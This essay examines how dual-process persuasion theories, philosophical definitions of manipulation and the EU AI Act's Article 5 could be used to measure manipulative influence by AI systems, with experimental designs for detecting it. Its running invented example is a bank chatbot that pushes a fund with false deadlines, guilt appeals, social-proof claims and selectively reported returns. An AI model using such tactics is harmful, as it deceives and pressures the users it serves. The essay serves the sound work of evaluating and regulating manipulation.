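# Using dual-process persuasion research to measure manipulative influence by AI systems

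## What two-route theories of persuasion say, and why AI evaluators want to use them

Persuasion research is the branch of social psychology that studies how messages change people's attitudes, that is, their general evaluations of people, things and issues. Since about 1980 its best-known theories have distinguished two ways for a message to succeed. People may think through the arguments and find them good, or they may accept the conclusion on the strength of something simpler, such as the speaker's status or the number of others who agree. Researchers who test AI systems have borrowed this distinction in the hope of separating manipulation, which gets round or impairs a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which works through honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine. (Where exactly the line falls is contentious, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)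 acknowledges.)

Evaluators need a theory of this kind because most tests of AI influence measure only how much people's views change. In an invented example, a bank runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about savings, and instructs it to steer them towards one particular fund. One version of the chatbot explains what the fund charges, how it has performed, when customers can withdraw their money and how it compares with an ordinary savings account. The other warns that the offer closes tonight, mentions that most people of the customer's age have already joined, and suggests that a responsible parent would not hesitate. Customers rate the fund from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average rises from 40 to 55 in both groups. Both versions therefore get the same belief-change score of 15 points.

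Real evaluations face the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, who stated a belief on a 0–100 scale before and after either talking to a model with a covert goal or reading information cards. They called their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because, as a footnote explains, the changes they recorded may partly reflect honest persuasion as well as manipulative cues. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI with human persuaders. The outcomes in those studies, such as attitude change, support for a policy, intentions, compliance, and ratings of how effective a message seemed, do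 not record how a person came to change their mind.

How an AI system influences people also matters legally. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, quotes Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Anyone applying this rule to the bank's chatbot has to find out which techniques it uses and whether they impair people's decisions, and the 15 points don't measure either.

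### The elaboration likelihood model

Two psychological theories dominate research on how people respond to persuasion by conversational agents, according to *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026). The first is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to make sense of conflicting findings. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) recount in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that by the 1970s, researchers had found that almost every factor they studied increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Even using an expert speaker sometimes reduced persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of such factors depends on how much the audience is thinking.

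Petty and Cacioppo call this thinking elaboration, the extent to which a person carefully considers information relevant to the issue. It ranges from giving the arguments no thought at all to scrutinising every argument and working the results into what the person already believes. Petty and Cacioppo imagine people hearing the US Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks their own tax return under the new rules, while another favours the plan because the Secretary seems credible.

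High elaboration requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when an issue affects them directly, and some are more motivated in general because they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. Ability depends on factors such as background knowledge, a comprehensible message and freedom from distraction. A customer about to invest her savings has good reason to study what the bank's chatbot has written. But if she does not know what an annual management charge is, she may be unable to weigh the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo expect her then to rely on simple cues, as an indifferent customer would.

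Attitude change follows the central route when it results from thinking about the merits of the arguments, and the peripheral route when it results from a simple cue, with little thought about the arguments. As people scrutinise the arguments more, cues matter relatively less, and vice versa.

Under this theory, nobody can sort the bank chatbot's sentences into arguments and cues without knowing something about the customer who reads them, so evaluators can't simply put fees and withdrawal rules on the central side and deadlines and guilt on the peripheral side. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a particular person judge the merits of the thing in question, and people differ in what they regard as merits. They describe a cigarette advertisement with a couple riding through mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For teenage smokers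 who care about the image a brand conveys, the scenery may be relevant information that they think about. For older non-smokers, it may be a cue that produces a moment's liking. Teenage non-smokers may be impressed by the twenty reasons simply because there are twenty.

The peripheral route can also involve considerable mental work. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to an unprepared student in a multiple-choice exam who reasons that "c" was the answer to the last two questions and so tries "b". The student is thinking deliberately, but about exams in general rather than the question. Central-route thinking can also be thoroughly biased. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents have a stake in the answer, so they may think hard but favor one side. The arguments people consider on this route don't have to be true either. Petty and Cacioppo mention that experimenters can build strong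 arguments for a laboratory study, fabricating information if necessary. A customer who carefully weighs false performance figures for the savings fund is on the central route.

The theory is attractive for measurement because it predicts how attitudes will differ after persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo predict that central-route attitudes last longer, resist counterarguments better and better predict behaviour. Their explanation is that someone who evaluates arguments one by one repeatedly recalls and revises what they know about the subject, which connects the attitude more closely to its supporting reasons and makes it easier to retrieve. They may also notice that they have thought about the matter and hold the opinion more confidently. Someone who relied on a cue may have consulted what they knew about the subject only once.

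This is close to the evaluator's problem of two equal scores. Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, report an experiment of 2013 in which Cárdaba, Briñol, Horcajo and Petty gave people compelling arguments in favour of a minority group and varied how able and motivated the readers were to think about them. Prejudice fell by the same amount under high and low thinking. The reductions that came with more thinking nevertheless lasted longer and stood up better to later attacks. If the theory is right, then, an evaluator could return to the bank's customers some weeks later and learn something about how they had originally changed their minds. (Whether findings of this sort replicate is a separate matter, and this one comes from the theory's own proponents.)

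Petty and Cacioppo limit the prediction to comparisons between people who received the same message and whose attitudes changed by the same amount. Enough repetition can also make a cue-based attitude durable, which is one reason advertisers repeat themselves. A customer who joins the fund because the offer was closing now owns part of it, so they have a motive to read about it and may end up with a well-supported attitude that began as a response to pressure. The attitude's persistence weeks later would then be weak evidence of what happened in the original conversation.

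### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken developed the other leading theory at about the same time. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) distinguished systematic processing, in which people try to understand and evaluate a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on simple rules learned from experience. These rules include "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength".

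Chaiken's first experiment began with 207 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts. Each read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome proposal, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to get it right, while others expected to discuss a different one. Students who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. The other students were influenced by the administrator's likeability but not by the number of arguments. Chaiken telephoned the students about ten days later, presenting the call as a campus opinion survey, and found support for the idea that opinion change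 based on content lasts longer than change based on the speaker.

Petty and Cacioppo could accept all of this too. The theories differ more in how they explain when people stop thinking, and in what they say can happen once people start. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, a later account of the theory, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe people as saving effort while trying to reach a level of confidence that satisfies them, the "sufficiency threshold". To use invented figures, a customer might want to be 80 per cent sure before she puts money into the fund. She learns that a well-known economist recommends it, applies the rule that experts know best, and becomes 60 per cent sure. The remaining gap of 20 points drives her to read the details, if she is able to. If 60 per cent had been enough for her, she would have relied on the economist's recommendation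 alone.

In the heuristic-systematic model both modes can run at once, so the economist's recommendation can still influence the reader after she begins to read. Chaiken and Ledgerwood contrast this with the elaboration likelihood model, whose two routes they describe as mutually exclusive. That description is a little unfair to Petty and Cacioppo, who wrote that cues become "relatively less important" as scrutiny increases and that attitudes result "mostly" from one source or the other. But Chaiken's theory is more specific about how the modes combine.

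A 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran shows how the two routes can combine. Participants read a favourable description of an invented telephone answering machine. It came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous mixtures of the two. Participants who believed that their opinions hardly counted went by the source and ignored the arguments. Among those who believed that their opinions would carry weight, only the arguments affected attitudes when the two conflicted, but source and arguments each had a separate effect when they agreed. When the arguments were ambiguous, this group's thoughts about the machine were more favourable if the description came from *Consumer Reports* than if it came from Kmart.

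That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect manipulation by measuring how much people think. These participants were thinking carefully, and the cue worked partly by influencing their thoughts. If the bank's chatbot first mentioned a famous backer and then offered a mixed set of facts, a diligent customer might study every fact and still judge them too favorably.

A 1998 study by Darke and colleagues, described by Chaiken and Ledgerwood, suggests that people can also use heuristics well or badly. Students learned that 80 per cent of their peers supported, or opposed, a new exam policy, according to a poll of either ten people or a thousand. Students whom the policy would not affect followed the majority whatever the size of the poll, while those it would affect gave more weight to the larger poll. A customer could take the same shortcut with the bank's claim that "most people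 your age have joined", or might reasonably ask how many people that is. Chaiken explains that both modes can serve the same desire for an accurate opinion, and that it is wrong to think of one as rational and the other as irrational.

### Type 1 and Type 2 thinking

AI papers often cite a third body of work alongside these two, known generally as dual-process theory. It covers thinking in general, including how people solve puzzles or judge risks when nobody is trying to persuade them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, favour a version in which rapid, autonomous Type 1 processes supply a default response, which slower Type 2 reasoning may then override. Many authors call the two types System 1 and System 2.

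*Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD* presents Evans and Stanovich's scheme, in which Type 1 processes are autonomous and do not need working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it, whereas Type 2 processes need it and support the mental simulation of possibilities. Type 1 processes are usually fast and unconscious, and Type 2 processes slow and conscious, but these traits do not define the types. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) points out that careful versions of the theory have also dropped the popular equation of Type 1 with emotion and Type 2 with reason. Psychologists still disagree about whether Type 2 processing begins only after Type 1 processing or competes with it from the start.

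Evans and Stanovich classify mental processes by how they operate, whereas Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion classifies attitude changes by what the thinking was about. Petty and Cacioppo warn that their two routes do not match the division between automatic and controlled processing. Central-route thinking is always controlled, but peripheral-route thinking may be either. For example, the exam student who works out that the answer is probably "b" is using Type 2 thinking on the peripheral route.

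All these theories describe the person receiving the message. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes this explicit for the elaboration likelihood model, which concerns how the target processes a message, not how the persuader came up with it. Researchers also apply dual-process terms to AI systems, which can cause confusion. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), for instance, likens models that answer without extended reasoning to System 1. But a chatbot that reasons at length before it replies may still produce a message that a customer accepts without thinking.

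### From fast thinking to manipulation

These theories readily suggest a test for manipulation, and several AI researchers have proposed one or come close. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation as taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics, and hold that manipulative strategies mainly aim to bypass rational decision-making. Kong, then a doctoral researcher at Rutgers University, makes the connection explicitly, writing that "manipulation depends on the System 1/heuristics mode", while rational persuasion relies on System 2 and systematic processing. Kong presents this as an assumption and cites no experiment that tests it, but still suggests a way to use it to measure manipulation. A language model would first judge whether readers will process a comment with System 1 or System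 2, then use that answer to decide whether the comment is manipulative.

If the mapping held, evaluators could use decades of experimental methods for detecting elaboration, and could treat people's failure to weigh the arguments as evidence of manipulation. The mapping implies that the bank chatbot's deadline and appeal to parental duty should work best on customers who are distracted or indifferent, and should have little effect on those who stop to think. The explanation of fees should show the opposite pattern, provided the facts are good.

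Some cases already fit badly. One is the nudge, a change in how someone presents options that alters people's choices without removing any option or much changing the incentives. For example, the bank's sign-up form might arrive with the savings fund already ticked, though the customer can untick it with one click. Some customers will probably keep the fund because they never consider the alternative. Yet Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it. Their definition of manipulation also includes misrepresenting information, and a customer can reason slowly and carefully from a false figure. Trust is another difficult case. People often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, as when a customer joins the fund because her sister, an accountant, recommends it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) observes that such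 testimony is unlikely to be manipulation.

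## Deciding what counts as bypassing deliberation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and how badly the ticked box, the false figure and the accountant sister damage the mapping depends on the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most definitions into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. An evaluator would measure something different under each definition, and would not reach the same verdict on the bank's chatbot under all of them.

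### Competing definitions

Under the definition closest to the two-route theories, manipulation bypasses reason. An evaluator who accepted this definition would measure elaboration and conclude that the less customers thought about the fund's merits, the more the chatbot had manipulated them. But Noggle explains that "bypass" is hard to define. If it means that deliberation plays no part at all, subliminal advertising would count as manipulation, supposing it worked as people imagine, but guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration would not. For example, a customer who reads the bank's remark about responsible parents has to understand it and think of her children before she can feel guilty.

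If "bypass" instead covers every non-rational influence, the definition is too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking may tell smokers nothing new, and people dress up for job interviews even though one day's clothes are poor evidence of what they are like at work. Few people would call either manipulative. Counting some emotional appeals as rational doesn't help much, because the definition must then specify which ones, and that is more or less the problem it was meant to solve.

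Massimo Renzo, as Noggle reports, holds that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to respond to reasons so that the person responds badly. He denies that they bypass reasoning at all. If so, a manipulated customer may well be thinking hard, and elaboration would be the wrong thing to measure.

Noggle's own 1996 account is one of the trickery accounts. It holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate people is to try to make their mental states fall short of such standards. An evaluator would therefore examine what customers believe, notice and feel after the conversation, including whether they think the offer closes tonight and whether they remember the deadline but forget the charges. Checking a belief against the facts is fairly straightforward, but it is harder to decide how much guilt a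 parent ought to feel about a savings fund. Philosophers in this group also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own standards, while others use objective ones. Objective standards suit AI evaluation better because evaluators don't have to establish what the chatbot's own standards are.

A customer might join the fund only to stop the chatbot from asking again. Trickery doesn't explain her choice, because she has no false beliefs and knows what the bank wants. In 2025 Noggle proposed that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which would include such cases because people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. An evaluator could ask customers whether they had chosen what they thought best. Noggle leaves open whether other philosophers will accept that giving in to pressure is a mistake of this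 kind.

Another influential definition makes secrecy essential. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. To apply this definition, an evaluator could put the sentence about "most people your age" into half of the chatbot's conversations, measure how much it raises sign-ups, and ask the new investors why they joined. If sign-ups rise but hardly anyone mentions other people's choices, the influence was probably hidden, although customers may have been embarrassed to admit it.

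Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that people often manipulate openly. In one of his examples, which comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she cancels the trip out of guilt, though his tactic is obvious. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that Janice yielded to coercion or to a bad reason, and that neither is manipulation.

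Klenk also objects that if secrecy is essential to manipulation, a salesperson's ploy stops being manipulative as soon as the buyer sees through it, so whether the salesperson manipulates depends on how alert the buyer is. This is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to judge the chatbot's conduct, since identical messages would be manipulative towards a naive customer but not towards a wary one. It matters less to an evaluator who wants to know how the messages affected each customer.

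Klenk's alternative is that manipulators are careless. They want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. This has a surprising consequence for the bank. Suppose its staff chose the patient explanation of charges and withdrawal rules only because it sold better than anything else they tried, and would have replaced it with a fake deadline if that had sold better still. The bank would then be manipulating customers with accurate information that they carefully consider. (Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects that parents of young children often manipulate them permissibly.)

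An evaluator couldn't detect such carelessness from the customers' thinking or beliefs. They would have to find out why the chatbot sends one message rather than another, perhaps by telling it that deadlines sell better than explanations and watching whether it stops explaining. The account does have an advantage for AI, because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the tactic. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries many website designs and keeps whichever increases purchases. It might settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, though nobody intended or foresaw it.

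*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* defines manipulative AI outputs by three conditions. First, the output is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviours, beliefs or preferences. Second, it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information. Third, this probably undermines people's independence of mind when they decide, or makes their decision-making worse or less sound. Rationally persuasive outputs also meet the first condition, but they provide relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Because the definition concerns what is likely, evaluators can look for mechanisms of influence in the text without having to prove that the model intended anything or that a particular person was manipulated.

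The condition about degraded decision-making matters because someone who uses a heuristic has not necessarily decided badly. El-Sayed and colleagues mention the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that intuition and simple heuristics can lead to better decisions than complex analysis in uncertain situations. Evaluators therefore need some reason to think that the chatbot made the decision worse. El-Sayed and colleagues also follow the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby in separating influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it by arousing a consciously felt emotion that conflicts with the person's considered judgement. The bank's appeal to guilt probably counters reason, and a customer might give in to it after thinking about the fund at length. They also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness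 coach may cite sound research on exercise while shaming the client about their body.

Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that influences can be more or less manipulative, depending on how many of several features they have and to what degree, with no clear boundary. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to AI in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They consider whether an influence is hidden, whether it exploits vulnerabilities and whether it is tailored to the individual, but they don't require all three to call it manipulation. They treat whether the influence is good for the user as a separate question.

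Noggle reports Barnhill's advice that, for many practical purposes, a shared definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Evaluators can follow this advice by, for example, measuring how often a chatbot invents deadlines. They can do this without settling what manipulation is, provided they are clear that they counted only invented deadlines.

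### Four cases

Equating peripheral persuasion with manipulation confuses how much people think with whether they are persuaded by something that should persuade them. These can vary separately, as in the following invented cases.

| | Honest reasons or a trustworthy cue | Misleading facts or an exploited cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful thought** | A customer studies the fund's charges and its complete record, and joins. | A customer studies a record that leaves out the fund's bad years, and joins. |
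| **Little thought** | A patient takes the tablets that her competent doctor recommends. | A customer joins in a hurry because the chatbot falsely says the offer closes tonight. |

The equation implies that both people who think carefully escaped manipulation and that both who think little were victims of it. This is plausible for the customer who studies the complete record and the one who hurries to meet the deadline, but wrong for the other two.

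Suppose that, before charges, the fund gained 9, 8 and 7 per cent in three years and lost 12 and 10 per cent in two others. The chatbot shows a customer only the three good years. She calculates an average gain of 8 per cent, subtracts an annual charge of 1.5 per cent, compares the remaining 6.5 per cent with the 4 per cent her savings account pays, and joins. Over all five years, however, the fund gained an average of only 0.4 per cent a year, or a loss of 1.1 per cent after charges.

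Every figure the chatbot gave her was true, and her arithmetic was correct. The trick worked because she did the sum, so a customer who glanced at the figures and lost interest would have been safer. This is manipulation much as Renzo describes it, because it uses the victim's own reasoning, but an evaluator who looked only at elaboration would classify it as rational persuasion. If Petty and Cacioppo are right about attitudes formed through the central route, her mistaken opinion will also be unusually durable.

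Suppose a patient takes tablets because her doctor recommends them. She has not read any trials of the tablets and might not understand the trials if she did. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, her doctor's expertise is a cue. But the doctor has examined her, knows the field and earns nothing from the prescription, so the recommendation is good evidence that the tablets will help. A definition of manipulation that included this kind of influence would wrongly apply to most good doctors.

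Noggle quotes a contrasting case, which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count as manipulation in their 1986 book. A doctor makes clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees in order to stay on good terms. The trusting patient and the intimidated one may think equally little about the merits of the drug, and both may end up taking the right one. But they agree for different reasons, which a measure of elaboration would not detect.

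Defenders of the equation have a good reply about the trusting patient, which is that she deliberated earlier. Over the years she has learned that doctors train for a long time and that this one is usually right. Her trust is a policy she would endorse if she thought about it, and would abandon if she discovered that the manufacturer was paying the doctor. The customer who hurried to join the fund would not endorse her reaction once she knew that the deadline was false. On this reading, persuasion bypasses deliberation when it depends on a response that the person would disown on reflection. Klenk makes a compatible point against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defines manipulation as a failure to sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Klenk replies that people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings they don't reflect on.

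Defenders can treat the selected returns as misleading information, which is a different wrong from manipulation. Evaluators would first check whether a message is accurate and reasonably complete, and would consider elaboration only if it is. This definition of manipulation is narrower than the one El-Sayed and colleagues use, but evaluators could accept that as long as they reported both checks.

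The original claim therefore has to be weakened. Little thought is one sign of manipulation, and it is useful once someone has established that the facts are correct and that the cue is a poor guide. Persuasion theory can't be used to establish either point. For example, measuring a patient's thinking can't show whether the doctor is competent.

### Message, thinking and result

People disagree over definitions partly because the word "manipulation" is ambiguous. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, points out that it can refer either to what a manipulator does or to what happens to the victim. Evaluators also need to distinguish how the victim thinks from what she ends up believing or choosing. A measure could therefore target features of the message, the receiver's processing of it, or the quality of the resulting belief or choice.

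Klenk illustrates the difference between processing and result with Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. If she had been, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how he came by it. If a bad dream had convinced him instead, his belief would have been false, but nobody would have manipulated him. Similarly, a customer whom the bank frightened with a false deadline may join a fund that turns out well, while another may misread an honest table and join a fund that doesn't suit her.

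Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that a system may use manipulative means even when it steers people towards healthier behaviour, and that the ethical problem remains if it bypasses their reasoning or consent. Honest persuasion can still cause harm, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone who is persuaded to cook a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. How accurate people's beliefs become is worth measuring for its own sake, but accuracy alone can't show whether anyone manipulated them.

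Features of the message are the easiest to study because evaluators can read a chatbot's replies before the model is released. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason for counting manipulative cues at that stage. They also argue that attempts at manipulation can harm people whatever their impact. They therefore use the frequency of cues as a proxy for what they call process harm, the wrong done to a person's reasoning, and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

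Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as affecting how the receiver reasons, but neither proxy captures that. A count of false deadlines shows how often the chatbot used the tactic, but not which customers panicked and which laughed. A change in belief does not show this either, as the bank's two equal scores of 15 points illustrate.

### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the text, contains the following conditions:

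- The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
- The distortion comes about by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- As a result, people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".
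- This happens in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to them or to others.

A practice must meet all the conditions to fall under the prohibition, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published its interpretation two days later in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). These guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*, and each case requires its own assessment.

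The Commission's reading of subliminal techniques resembles the definitions that stress secrecy and the bypassing of reason. The Act doesn't define these techniques directly, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the guidelines. The Commission infers from Article 5 and Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that they are inherently covert, operating beyond conscious awareness and capable of bypassing a person's rational defences. But the recital also covers people who know that someone is using subliminal techniques on them but cannot resist. Article 5 also lists manipulative and deceptive techniques alongside subliminal ones, so the bank could not defend a false deadline merely by pointing out that customers had read it consciously.

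To apply the prohibition to the bank, a regulator would need evidence about the techniques in the chatbot's messages, how customers processed those messages (whether their ability to make an informed decision was impaired), and the results (the changed decision and the harm). Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation primarily through harmful outcomes. Harm is a demanding condition, but even a large loss would not be enough if the bank had used none of the listed techniques. The bank's instructions to its chatbot might also be evidence, because the article covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior. An instruction to invent deadlines would be much stronger evidence than an instruction to recommend the fund, which would prove little.

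The condition about informed decisions is the closest to what persuasion researchers measure, but it differs from elaboration. A decision is informed only if the information is good, so the customer who averaged three selected years could not make an informed decision despite thinking carefully. The Act also refers to people's ability, whereas elaboration depends on both ability and motivation. One customer may skim an accurate description of the fund because savings bore her, and another because the chatbot has told her that the offer is about to close. A researcher might record equally little thought in both, but the chatbot impaired only the second customer's ability to decide.

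An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning customers to conversations with or without the deadline and comparing how well they weigh the same facts. The comparison could also show whether the deadline leads people to join who would otherwise have declined. The evaluator would need separate evidence of significant harm, such as how much money customers lost and whether they could afford to lose it.

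## Testing whether people weighed the arguments

To find out whether customers weighed the facts about a fund, an evaluator can do what persuasion researchers usually do, which is vary the quality of the arguments and see whether attitudes differ. Asking customers is unreliable because people often don't know what changed their minds, and few will admit to joining a fund without thinking. Customers who weigh the arguments should rate the fund higher after good ones than after poor ones, while those who go by a cue, such as the name of a famous investor, should rate it about the same either way.

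### The standard experiment

The researchers first write a pool of arguments for one conclusion. They ask a separate group of people to think about these carefully and write down their reactions. An argument counts as strong if it draws mostly favourable thoughts in this pretest, and weak if the thoughts are mostly unfavourable. The conclusion in one set by Petty and Cacioppo, which many other researchers have reused, is that American universities should make students pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (Van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken, 2002) reproduces one of the strong arguments, which is that undergraduates' grades rose by 31 per cent at Duke University after the exam came in, but by only 8 per cent at comparable universities without one. One of the weak arguments concerned the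 anxiety that the exam would cause.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assign each participant to the strong or the weak set of arguments. Both sets support the same conclusion and should be about equally long. People may learn from experience that compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed, as Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) explain in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. If the strong set were longer, it could persuade people who had noticed only its length.

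The researchers also vary how much people can think, or how much they want to. *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (O'Keefe, 1995) mentions experimenters who added static or beeps to a recorded message, or had listeners monitor a bank of flashing lights. Other experimenters impose a time limit, or change how much the topic matters to the participants.

Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann used the last of these methods in *Central and Peripheral Routes* (1983), with advertisements for an invented disposable razor. They told some of the 160 students that the razor would soon be sold locally and that their gift at the end would be a razor of their choice. They told the others that it would be sold elsewhere and that their gift would be a toothpaste of their choice. The strong advertisement claimed, among other things, that the razor gave twice as many close shaves as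 its nearest competitor. The weak one said that the razor floated in water. Each version showed either famous athletes or ordinary Californians as endorsers.

The students rated the razor from −4 to +4. Across both kinds of endorser, students with a reason to care gave it an average of 1.89 after strong arguments and −1.23 after weak ones, a gap of 3.12 points. Students with little reason to care gave it averages of 1.42 and 0.55, a gap of 0.87. The athletes raised ratings by about a point in this second group but did not raise them in the first.

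Researchers can also use a questionnaire to measure how inclined people already are to think. In a 1983 study that Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* summarises, students who scored high on need for cognition liked the comprehensive exam more after strong arguments than after weak ones. Argument strength made less difference to low scorers. An evaluator could add the questionnaire to a test of the bank's chatbot without distracting anyone. But people who enjoy thinking may also know more about savings or have had more practice with percentages, so this comparison is less conclusive than one that assigns distraction at random.

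### The argument-quality interaction

The result that matters in these experiments is a difference between two differences. The argument-quality interaction is the advantage of strong over weak arguments when people can think carefully, minus the same advantage when they cannot:

(strong − weak, with full attention) − (strong − weak, when distracted)

For the razor, with personal relevance in place of attention, it is 3.12 − 0.87 = 2.25 points.

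Suppose an evaluator tests two versions of the bank's chatbot. Both use the same arguments for the fund, either strong or weak, but one presents them plainly while the other adds the deadline, the remark about people of the customer's age and the appeal to responsible parents. Half the customers have to count tones while they read. Every group starts with an average rating of 40 out of 100 and finishes with the invented average shown below.

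| | Strong, full attention | Weak, full attention | Strong, distracted | Weak, distracted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain chatbot** | 62 | 50 | 57 | 55 | (62 − 50) − (57 − 55) = 10 |
| **Pressing chatbot** | 58 | 55 | 57 | 55 | (58 − 55) − (57 − 55) = 1 |

Customers end at an average of about 56 across each chatbot's four groups, so a belief-change score would be about 16 points for both chatbots. The interaction, however, differs clearly between them.

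Handley and Runnion (2011) describe the standard inference that people have made an effort to consider arguments if strong ones produce more favourable attitudes than weak ones. The plain chatbot's score of 10 supports that conclusion for its customers, whose opinions of the fund depended on what the arguments said, and more so when they could concentrate. Something else also influenced them, perhaps the bank's name or the chatbot's fluent manner, since attentive customers who received weak arguments still ended at 50, ten points above where they started.

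The pressing chatbot's score of 1 would be hard to interpret alone. These customers might have found the strong and weak arguments similar, or been too tired to concentrate even without the tones. The plain chatbot's results help rule out these explanations, because the same arguments produced a gap of 12 points when it presented them. If customers were randomly assigned to the chatbots, and there were enough of them to measure a difference between differences reliably, the added pressure is the likely cause of the low score.

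Even then, the evaluator would not know how the pressure worked. It may have stopped customers from thinking about the charges, or they may have thought about the charges at length, found them too high, and joined out of guilt anyway. In the terms of the previous section, the first would be bypassing reason and the second countering it, but both would reduce the interaction.

A low score can also come from people who think carefully under every condition. If the tones were too easy to count, distracted customers might rate the fund at 62 and 50, just as attentive ones do, and the interaction would be 12 − 12 = 0. An evaluator who reported only the zero would wrongly conclude that nobody had weighed the arguments. Evaluators therefore need to report both gaps along with the interaction, and to include a check that the distraction worked, such as how many arguments each group remembers.

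### Asking people what they thought

Researchers often supplement the ratings with thought-listing, in which participants write down what went through their minds. In *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, participants read about a shower foam and then listed up to ten thoughts, each in a separate box. Two coders independently marked each thought as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. The researchers subtracted the number of unfavourable thoughts from the number of favourable ones and divided by the total number of thoughts. A customer who listed three favourable thoughts about the fund, one unfavourable and one neutral would score (3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

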